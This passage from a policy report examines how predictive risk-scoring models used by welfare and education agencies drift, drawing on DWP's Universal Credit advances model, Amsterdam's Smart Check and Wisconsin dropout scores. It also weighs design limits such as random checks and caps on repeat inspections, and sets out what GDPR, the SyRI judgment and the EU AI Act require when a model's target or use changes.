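The overall rate has fallen even though the model has become worse. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring conditional performance, which here means checking whether half of the claimants with a predicted risk of 50 per cent still have an overpayment. They prove that this works without correcting for the missing people if, among people with the same score, staff's choice of whom to help is either unrelated to risk or biased by an amount that stays constant over time. For example, if the people nobody phones always have a risk 10 points lower than others with the same score, the chart will be 10 points too low throughout, and a 20-point rise will still appear as 20 points. But if staff get better at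 spotting trouble from a claimant's voice, neither condition holds. The method also needs enough people whom nobody helped, and in the example only ten are left.

To decide when a gap is too large to be chance, they use a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small errors until they become visible. Let y be 1 if a person had the target outcome and 0 if not, and let p be the predicted probability. In the simplest case, the chart's value after t people is

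C(t) = the largest value, over all starting points s, of |(yₛ − pₛ) + … + (yₜ − pₜ)|

While the predictions are right, the differences tend to cancel. If the model predicts 20 per cent and the true rate rises to 25 per cent, each new case adds 0.05 on average, so the sum grows by an average of 20 over 400 cases. Chance alone would typically move it by about 8. The chart covers every possible starting point because nobody knows when the change began. An alarm goes off when C(t) crosses a limit, which the monitoring team sets according to how many false alarms it will tolerate.

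Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied such a chart to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, in an earlier version of this work titled *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. The alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was frozen, but a model that they kept retraining stayed accurate. They warn that retraining data must stay separate from monitoring data.

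A chart like this compares predictions with labels, so it can detect concept drift but not a poor target. It can't replace comparing the proxy with the goal.

### What Britain's benefits department found

DWP uses machine learning to score requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that new claimants later repay. The model refers high-scoring requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a fairness analysis of the year to March 2025. For each group, it gives the rate at which the model referred requests and the share of referrals that staff then refused, both relative to a comparison group. Multiplying the two gives the group's rate of refused referrals per scored request, relative to the comparison group.

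| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral | Refused referrals per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
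| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.2 |

The figure of 49 is less dramatic than it looks because people aged 66 or over made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model referred their requests almost three times as often as those of people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be right.

DWP considers a result good when both ratios point in the same direction, because it reasons that referrals should match how common fraud is among a group's requests. But the share of referrals that staff refuse is a hit rate, which doesn't measure how common fraud is in the whole group. As a result, the department's test passed couples, whose referrals were about a quarter as likely to be right as those of single claimants, and raised a concern about non-UK nationals, whose referrals were right almost as often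 as those of UK nationals. An ordinary outcome test would have raised a concern about couples and passed non-UK nationals.

The analysis gives only ratios, but they still limit one of the underlying rates. Staff can't have refused more than 100 per cent of single claimants' referrals, so the ratio means they refused at most 24 per cent of couples'. By the department's own definition, the model therefore wrongly flagged at least three quarters of the couples it referred. Because of infra-marginality, this doesn't prove unequal treatment at the threshold, but it still seems a poor outcome.

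An equal hit rate is not enough either. About the same share of referrals was wrong in both groups, so wrongful referrals were also about 2.3 times as common per request from non-UK nationals.

The system has safeguards. Staff aren't shown the score or told that the model made the referral, and the department also sends them some randomly chosen low-risk requests. Among wrongly flagged requests that staff approved, the median delay was one day. The department says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of each group, because if half the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2 without reweighting.

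That sample could show how common refusals are in each group, including among requests the model rated as low-risk, but the published analysis doesn't give refusal rates by group. DWP told MPs in a letter that it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances overall. It estimated this fraud at between zero and £60 million in 2024–25, and said the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff refused.

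### From "fairness" to "effectiveness"

After its 2025 analysis, DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and decided to retrain it. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the previous analysis, from February 2024, had found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. An audit can leave out a group whose members don't supply the data it needs. The 2025 analysis covered only one characteristic that the department counted as legally protected, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional equality questions.

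Couling told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that he had renamed the fairness assessment an "effectiveness assessment". He argued that fraudsters hide among protected groups, for instance by pretending to be disabled, so a model that finds fraudsters will appear to target those groups. He is right that a fraudster who invents an age or illness is recorded under the invented one, but his argument doesn't fit the department's own figures on illness, which show that the model was much less likely to refer people who reported an illness than those who didn't. An auditor can also largely avoid the problem by looking at people whose requests staff approved, since most of them presumably told the truth.

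Couling's explanation for the age gap is also incomplete. Pensioners can normally get Universal Credit only through a younger partner, so he said the model treats such couples as unusual. An MP pointed out that the gap began at 45. Couling replied that pensioners sometimes have much younger partners, but if such couples caused most of the gap, one might expect the model to refer couples more often than single people, and it referred them less often. Separate figures for couples with one pensioner would show whether he is right.

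The IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, examined classified information, visited the department and was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. This is useful evidence about the inputs, but it doesn't explain why the model had referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other inputs could carry the same information, or the model could have changed since the 2025 analysis. In July 2026, DWP sent MPs a newer assessment under the new name with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

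### An answer in October, a test in November

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and what the rates were for each protected group. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of the rates, although it had published ratios for the advances model the year before.

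Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Both statements can be true. A review is not formally a fraud investigation, and the word "directly" allows for a model that sends a claim to an employee, who may then refer it to investigators. But a reader of the October answer could easily have concluded that no model helped decide whose claims the department examined for fraud.

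The department has also described the purpose of these reviews in different ways. In December 2025, its most senior official told MPs that targeted case reviews dealt with claims the department could identify as fraudulent. According to the October answer, they check claims "at risk of being incorrect", which would include honest mistakes. An auditor would need to know whether the new model predicts fraud or incorrect claims in general. The auditor could then follow a few thousand of the claims it selects to see how many end in a correction, a debt, a fraud investigation or nothing.

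The new use could affect far more people than the advances model does. Staff reviewed 900,000 cases in the year before the December hearing, and even at the later hit rate of 28 per cent, they find no error of the kind they look for in nearly three quarters of reviews. Because the model is still being tested, the department could mix randomly chosen claims with those the model selects, without telling reviewers which are which. It could then publish the hit rate for each group before deciding whether to expand the model's use.

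## Which design limits work, and when should prediction be dropped?

An audit can show that a target has drifted, but by then the system has already selected people on the wrong grounds. Design limits are rules that an agency sets before launch to prevent drift or reduce the harm from it. All have drawbacks, and most fail in predictable ways.

### What random checks cost

Random inspections give an agency labels that don't depend on its earlier suspicions, but they lower the hit rate. Suppose targeted checks find errors 40 per cent of the time and random ones 18 per cent, the rate in CNAF's random sample. If the agency makes a tenth of its checks at random, its overall hit rate is

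0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 18% = 37.8%

In 1,000 checks, it finds 378 errors instead of 400 and inspects 22 more people who have made none.

This probably overstates the loss, because the agency can drop the 100 least promising checks on its list instead of 100 average ones. If the least promising checks would have found errors 25 per cent of the time, the agency finds only 7 fewer errors by replacing them, and the hit rate falls to 39.3 per cent.

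A percentage is a poor way to set how many checks are random, because the precision of the results depends on the number of random checks. CNAF learns a lot from 6,000 random checks a year, though they are a tiny part of its total. A town that makes 200 checks a year would get only 20 random ones from a 10 per cent share, and it could easily find two errors among them one year and six the next without any change in the underlying error rate.

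If the agency chose everyone at random, it would find far fewer errors, 180 per 1,000 checks instead of 400. According to the minutes of CNAF's ethics committee, the Council of Europe has encouraged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models and choose people at random, or at least to justify the targeting very rigorously. Random checks also fall on people nobody has reason to suspect, so a random request for documents is easier to defend than a random home visit.

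### Freezing the model and the target

A frozen model cannot learn from the results of its own checks, which is why CNAF freezes its model for several years. (A system that has to keep learning could instead use something like the urn correction.) But a frozen model becomes outdated. In tests between April and July 2025, CNAF (2025) found that its new model beat the 2018 version then in use on both the share of files with a large overpayment and the average overpayment.

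A scheduled review limits this problem if the model stops running on a fixed date unless someone has tested it and approved its renewal. If the model keeps running by default, people can put off the review for years.

Frequent retraining doesn't guarantee a current model either. Wisconsin's education department trains a new model every year to predict which pupils will graduate from high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the department trained its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on data from pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because it had to wait years to see whether pupils graduated on time.

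An agency can change how it uses a model even when the model itself is frozen. A written target can cover such changes if it also records the labelling rule, the threshold and the permitted actions, and if changing any of them requires outside approval. Under such a rule, ICE would have needed outside approval before removing the recommendation to release.

The rule delays even corrections that everybody wants. It also fails if its wording is loose. In the Dutch childcare model, "incorrect" covered both typing errors and invented children, so officials could have shifted from one to the other without changing the wording.

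### Caps on repeated checks

*La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by France's ombudsperson, the Défenseur des droits, describes how over-targeting becomes over-checking of certain groups. A cap on checks per person can limit this. French inspectors checked 63 per cent of households with scores above 0.9 within a year. If a household's score stayed above 0.9 for three years and its chance of a check stayed at 63 per cent a year, it would have 1.9 checks on average and a 25 per cent chance of being checked in all three years. A cap of one check in three years would prevent the second and third checks.

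The cap would also protect a dishonest claimant who has just passed a check and knows they won't be checked again soon. An exception for new evidence would help, as long as a new high score doesn't count as evidence.

A different kind of limit caps each group's share of checks. Single parents made up 16 per cent of French households and 49 per cent of the checks prompted by the tool. Capping every group at twice its share of households would reduce single parents' share of checks to 32 per cent, moving 170 of every 1,000 checks to other people. If 40 per cent of the cancelled checks would have found errors, compared with 30 per cent of their replacements, the agency would find 17 fewer errors per 1,000 checks. But inspectors could still use all the checks allowed for single parents on the poorest of them, and the agency can't apply a cap to groups it has no data on.

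### Human review

Human review works only if reviewers judge each file for themselves. Suppose 600 of 1,000 flagged people have done nothing wrong, and careful reviewers would clear 70 per cent of those 600, or 420. If reviewers accept the score in half of the cases without reading the file, they clear only 210.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) describes over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of making decisions under pressure, and wants agencies to plan for it with pilots and audits. Evidence from earlier cases is mixed on whether people correct a tool's errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected much of their tool's racial gap, but doctors corrected only a little of the gap in the health score. ICE officers hardly resisted when their software stopped recommending release.

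Hiding the score should reduce deference to it, but reviewers may still treat a file's place in the queue as a reason for suspicion. An agency can test for this by adding random files to the queue without telling reviewers. If reviewers send the random files on for investigation as often as the flagged ones, either the score is useless or the reviewers aren't reading the files carefully.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

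Amsterdam combined human review with a fairness constraint in training. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* documents the result unusually well, because the city released several versions of its model and ran the journalists' tests on real data.

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers screened new welfare applications by hand, and more than half of the investigations that followed found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share of them to find errors. It hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save 2.4 million euros a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

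The model predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy" and flagged those that scored above 0.56. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Staff could see how each characteristic affected the score. The labels, taken from about 3,400 past investigations, were less sound because staff had to use subjective judgment when labelling, as the city admitted. A rule against changing the written target would not have kept its meaning constant.

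The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes welfare recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and exclude age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was due to begin.

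### Choosing a definition of fairness

A fairness constraint needs a definition of fairness, and Amsterdam's first model looked different under each one:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

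The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model treated Dutch applicants more harshly by the third measure.

These measures conflict when the groups differ in how many applications carry the "investigation worthy" label. Let p be that share, d the share of flags that are wrong, and t the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. Then, among people not worth investigating,

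wrongly flagged rate = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × t

The table implies that p was about 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. Even if d and t were the same for both groups, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would be about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing one disparity will always increase another.

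The city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 45 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. If each of the 60 gets a weight of 0.875 and each of the 45 a weight of about 1.17, with opposite adjustments for everyone else, the weighted share is 52.5 per cent in both groups. The model is then less likely to treat signs of a non-Western background as signs of error.

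### What happened in the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. After reweighting the data, it used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in a 2023 pilot. The table shows which groups were wrongly flagged more often, by the city's chosen measure.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
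| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighting also widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for.

Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Chance may have played a part, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, a fair model would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If the figures were 30 and 36.6 per cent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

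Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, although internal tests had shown a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy. It led to more investigations rather than fewer. This happened despite three stages of human work. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff were also trained and instructed not to trust the model too much.

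The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, but it might not have removed the new gaps.

The project team wanted about another year, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

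### The case for dropping prediction

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that technical changes cannot fix predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. At present, critics have to prove that such systems do harm. Wang and colleagues would instead presume the systems illegitimate until their developers showed otherwise, and they provide 27 questions for developers to answer.

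"Against Predictive Optimization" argues that, besides the problems with proxies, changing data, gaming and unequal errors, social outcomes are hard to predict and proper appeals use up the time the software was meant to save. It also argues that a correct prediction may not show what to do. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could detain that person or send a reminder, and reminders by themselves reduce missed hearings.

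Kleinberg and colleagues argued that some decisions need only a prediction, just as a forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement, which does little good if the patient dies soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues respond that denying surgery to the 10 per cent of patients at highest predicted risk of death would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have lived, or nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Predicting who will die soon also doesn't show who would benefit most from surgery.

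*Against Predictive Optimization* tests its seven objections on eight important systems, including Allegheny County's screening tool and the health product that predicted costs, and finds at least partial evidence for all 56 combinations. Much of that evidence is circumstantial, and some comes from similar systems or the researchers' own analysis. The findings are a good reason to demand answers from a developer, but weaker evidence that every new system will fail. Smart Check fits the paper's definition of predictive optimization loosely, since it looked for errors in existing applications and learned from investigators' judgments, but most of the objections still apply to it.

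As alternatives to prediction, Wang and colleagues suggest lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, or simple categories such as the age groups that American states used for early COVID-19 vaccination. People could understand those categories, argue about them and estimate when their turn would come. But organised groups can lobby to be put in a better category, and a lottery would be a poor way to set bail. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

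### Did individual scores help Wisconsin's pupils?

Accurate predictions can have little proven benefit, as in Wisconsin. Since 2012, the state's education department has given schools risk scores for pupils in grades 5 to 8, based on more than 40 characteristics. The scores ranked about 215,000 eighth-graders fairly well by how likely they were to graduate on time. Nearly 97 per cent of those rated low-risk did so, compared with 83 per cent of those rated moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those rated high-risk.

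Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the ratings helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly alike, but the department advised schools to help the high-risk ones first. A high-risk rating raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The ratings may therefore have had no effect or quite a large one. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* describes the study as finding no improvement, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. It also reports The Markup's finding that the scores may have wrongly worsened teachers' impressions of pupils, especially pupils of colour.

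The scores could also put pupils in the wrong order. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. A school that helped those with the lowest predicted chance first would have put the white pupils ahead, although both groups needed it equally.

Perdomo and colleagues then tested a simpler method that used only school and district data, such as size, budget and average income. Adding individual characteristics made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the simpler method still identified a group of pupils at least as suitable for help. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the simpler approach was also "much more actionable", since the state could direct money or training to whole schools.

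This argument assumes that help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. It also depends on Wisconsin's segregation, and the researchers caution against applying it to places like New York City. It transfers badly to fraud checks because investigating a whole neighbourhood would burden everyone in it, whereas extra tutoring does little harm to a pupil who would have graduated anyway.

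### Are algorithms easier to repair than people?

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, argues for repair by comparing two studies. In one, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés and found that white-sounding names brought 50 per cent more callbacks. The work took months, could not show which firms were at fault and led to no easy remedy. In the other, the health study by Obermeyer and colleagues that Mullainathan co-wrote, the researchers could test the algorithm directly, and many health systems accepted their free help in repairing it.

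Amsterdam's experience partly supports this argument. The city could test its model before anyone relied on it, and it discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it needed a baseline for the model. But its repair, which was to reweight its investigators' past judgments, did not last. Those judgments were the only labels the city had, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues had better labels for health needs, such as patients' illnesses. Reweighting changed how much each judgment counted but did not show which ones were right.

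Repair is therefore most promising when an agency has an independent measure of what it wants. Prediction is much harder to justify when the agency has no label it trusts, as in Amsterdam, or when a simpler method does as well, as in Wisconsin. An agency that drops the model still has to examine whatever replaces it, since caseworkers can be biased too. Mullainathan also says repair depends on "proper regulation", with stored data and a well-funded agency of trained auditors, which the United States did not have in 2019.

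### Preventing the errors

Prevention can help people whom no inspector would reach. Suppose 18,000 of 100,000 households have a large overpayment. An agency that inspects 2,000 households and has a hit rate of 40 per cent finds 800 of these overpayments. A better form would prevent as many if it stopped 4.4 per cent of the 18,000, and those families would never have a debt to repay.

A year after France introduced pre-filled income declarations, claimants were confirming 96 per cent of them without asking for a change, and CNAF credits the forms with greatly reducing errors. People may confirm a wrong figure without noticing, so the 96 per cent doesn't measure accuracy. A fault in an employer's data can now affect many claims at once, and pre-filled income doesn't help with changes such as a partner moving in.

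Claimants also need to be able to correct the figures safely. CNAF's new model raises the scores of people who repeatedly lower their pre-filled income, so the agency could investigate some of them for correcting real mistakes.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city didn't instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used an algorithm to identify tax relief applications that qualify, according to the Algorithm Register's entry *Discharge advice tool*. An employee makes the final decision, so an applicant the algorithm misses can still get the relief.

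## What does the law require when a target or use changes?

Few laws mention target drift, but several attach duties to the changes that cause it. Suppose inspectors at the invented housing agency start labelling honest mistakes as fraud, and the agency lowers its threshold from 0.3 to 0.15. The agency also passes its scores to the city's landlord service, which uses them to decide who may keep a tenancy. Most legal regimes would cover only some of these changes.

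### Purpose limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit purposes and prohibits them from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, an organisation must consider, among other things, how closely the old and new purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect people. Consent or a suitable law can permit an incompatible use.

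Without either of these, the tenancy decisions would probably be unlawful, because people gave the agency their details to get housing support and could now lose their homes because of those details. The new label is harder to challenge. If the agency stated its purpose as "preventing fraud and error", that phrase covers both the old label and the new one. A narrower purpose, such as "finding deliberate deception", would give a claimant an argument against the new label. The benefits statute itself sometimes sets a limit, as when the South African High Court ruled that "income" did not mean every bank deposit.

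Purpose limitation hardly affects the lower threshold, since the agency is using the same data for the same purpose. But the GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and the organisation must review it at least when the risk changes. Halving the threshold should count as such a change. The agency decides for itself whether the risk has changed, though, and doesn't have to publish the review.

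### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them. Organisations often argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because an employee makes the final decision.

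The EU's Court of Justice weakened that defence in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that any decision was the lender's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people in her position would have a gap in their legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

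A score's legal status can therefore change while the software stays the same. A score that staff only glance at may fall outside Article 22, but the same score may come under it once a manager tells staff to follow it. The rule covers a kind of drift that is easy to miss, although someone affected still has to find out and complain.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to a list of people to inspect. In the French benefits case, CNAF denies that its score is a decision. La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants reply that inspectors' lists are sorted by score, and that a score with no significant effect on checks would be unnecessary and so unlawful anyway. Their second argument is a little overstated, since a score could help inspectors without determining whom they visit.

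### The judgment against SyRI

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and similar abuses. SyRI combined data such as work, tax, benefit and debt records from many public bodies and reported people who seemed worth investigating.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology to do it. But it found that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because it was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people that SyRI had reported them. Outsiders could not check whether the system discriminated, which was a particular concern because the government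 had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The court left open whether a SyRI report was an automated decision under the GDPR.

The SyRI judgment is relevant because outsiders could not have discovered a change in the system's target, whether in the label, the threshold or the indicators. The court did not find that the target had drifted. The government did not appeal, so no higher court tested the reasoning.

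### How discrimination law tests a proxy

In EU law, a rule that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once claimants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify the rule.

A benefits agency can usually show a legitimate aim, such as protecting public money. It must then show that its proxy serves that aim, which is difficult if it says it is looking for fraud but its model mostly finds mistakes on forms. Finally, it must show that no less harmful method would work about as well. Experiments can provide evidence on this. For example, Elzayn and colleagues' simulated tax model worked about as well without six inputs that had widened the racial gap. A European agency with a similar result would struggle to call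 those inputs necessary.

This test is based on effects, so it can cover a new label, a lower threshold, a new use or a feedback loop, whether or not anyone intended the change. But it normally applies only after people have been harmed, and claimants need statistics that the agency may not have collected.

It also protects only certain groups, which vary by setting. The EU's directive on race covers social security but excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The EU's general rules on age and disability cover employment but not benefits. Poverty is not a protected characteristic in these directives, but economic vulnerability is one in French law, and the claimants in the French case also rely on it. If a fraud score drifts towards flagging people with irregular wages, they may have no claim in many countries unless they also belong to a protected group.

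### What the EU's AI Act bans and regulates

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers software that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Robodebt's averaging used a formula that officials had written, so the Act would probably not have covered it.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned some ways of scoring people. One ban covers scores based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the scores lead to bad treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. Another covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, if the predictions are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Because the first ban depends partly on how people are treated, a lawful score can become unlawful when its use changes. The landlord service's use of benefit scores might be an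 example.

The Act allows most systems that score people but classes many of them as high-risk. Its high-risk list includes uses in hiring, credit, policing and migration, and decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. A listed system can sometimes be exempt if it only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles people, according to the Act's text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. An agency therefore can't exempt a fraud score that profiles people by calling it preparatory. The exemption may also be narrower than many companies expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). An agency could still argue that its system was never on the list because choosing whom to inspect is not deciding on a benefit.

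High-risk systems that keep learning after release must be designed to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs affect their later inputs. This rule on feedback loops clearly applies to software that updates itself, but less clearly to a model like Rotterdam's, which staff retrained every year. Separate rules on training data require checks for bias, including bias that arises when outputs influence later inputs.

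The provider, which is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, must also monitor its performance after release. This requirement has two weaknesses:

- Monitoring "should not cover sensitive operational data" from law enforcement bodies that use a system, according to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Records of where patrols went could fall into this category, and researchers would need them to detect a feedback loop.
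- The EU dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A provider could therefore choose to track only accuracy against its own target.

The same regulation makes bias audits easier by letting organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. But they must not give other parties access to the data, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. Equality bodies can obtain the documents they need for their work through the authority that supervises the system.

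### When a change needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system modified in this way counts as a new system.

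CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the software to choose existing staff for promotion, based on attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the supplier provides, because the code and training data stay the same but the risk to applicants may change. It is also unclear whether yearly retraining counts, even if it shifts the system's performance between groups.

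CERRE, a think tank, wants the Commission to settle such cases by issuing criteria and examples. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series that included its analysis, have an interest in a narrow definition. The unclear cases are real, though, and two of them are common ways for a target to drift.

The exemption for foreseen changes creates a larger gap. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. If the housing agency's assessment covers every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the agency can later lower the threshold from 0.3 to 0.15 without a new assessment. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body checks it. If the only change is that inspectors start recording mistakes as fraud, the software stays the same until somebody retrains it.

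A change to one system can also mainly affect another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to predict the risks of surgery and a second to warn of problems afterward. The second program sets a more sensitive alarm for patients with a high predicted surgical risk. A planned update to the first program would probably not count as substantial, but it could make the second less reliable even if the second stayed the same.

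### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards to help providers comply. Only one standard, on quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

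Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender's old model has no such deadline. If CNAF's model counts as high-risk and its design stays the same, the agency could use it from January 2026 until August 2030 before these rules apply. Its previous model lasted about six years, so the new one might be near retirement by then.

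It is doubtful whether a lower threshold or a harsher use would count as a change in "design". An organisation might therefore be able to change which people an old system selects, or what happens to them, while keeping its exemption.

### Federal agencies and Illinois employers

The United States has no general federal statute like the AI Act. Its main rules for federal agencies are in an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. As in the SCHUFA ruling, whether a score qualifies depends on how staff use it, so it could become high-impact when managers give it more weight.

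The monitoring is meant to detect changes to the system and to the context in which staff use it, so it could cover all three of the housing agency's changes. But each agency judges its own compliance, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements. If the memorandum had existed in 2017, the officials who removed the recommendation to release from ICE's software would have had the change reviewed by their own department.

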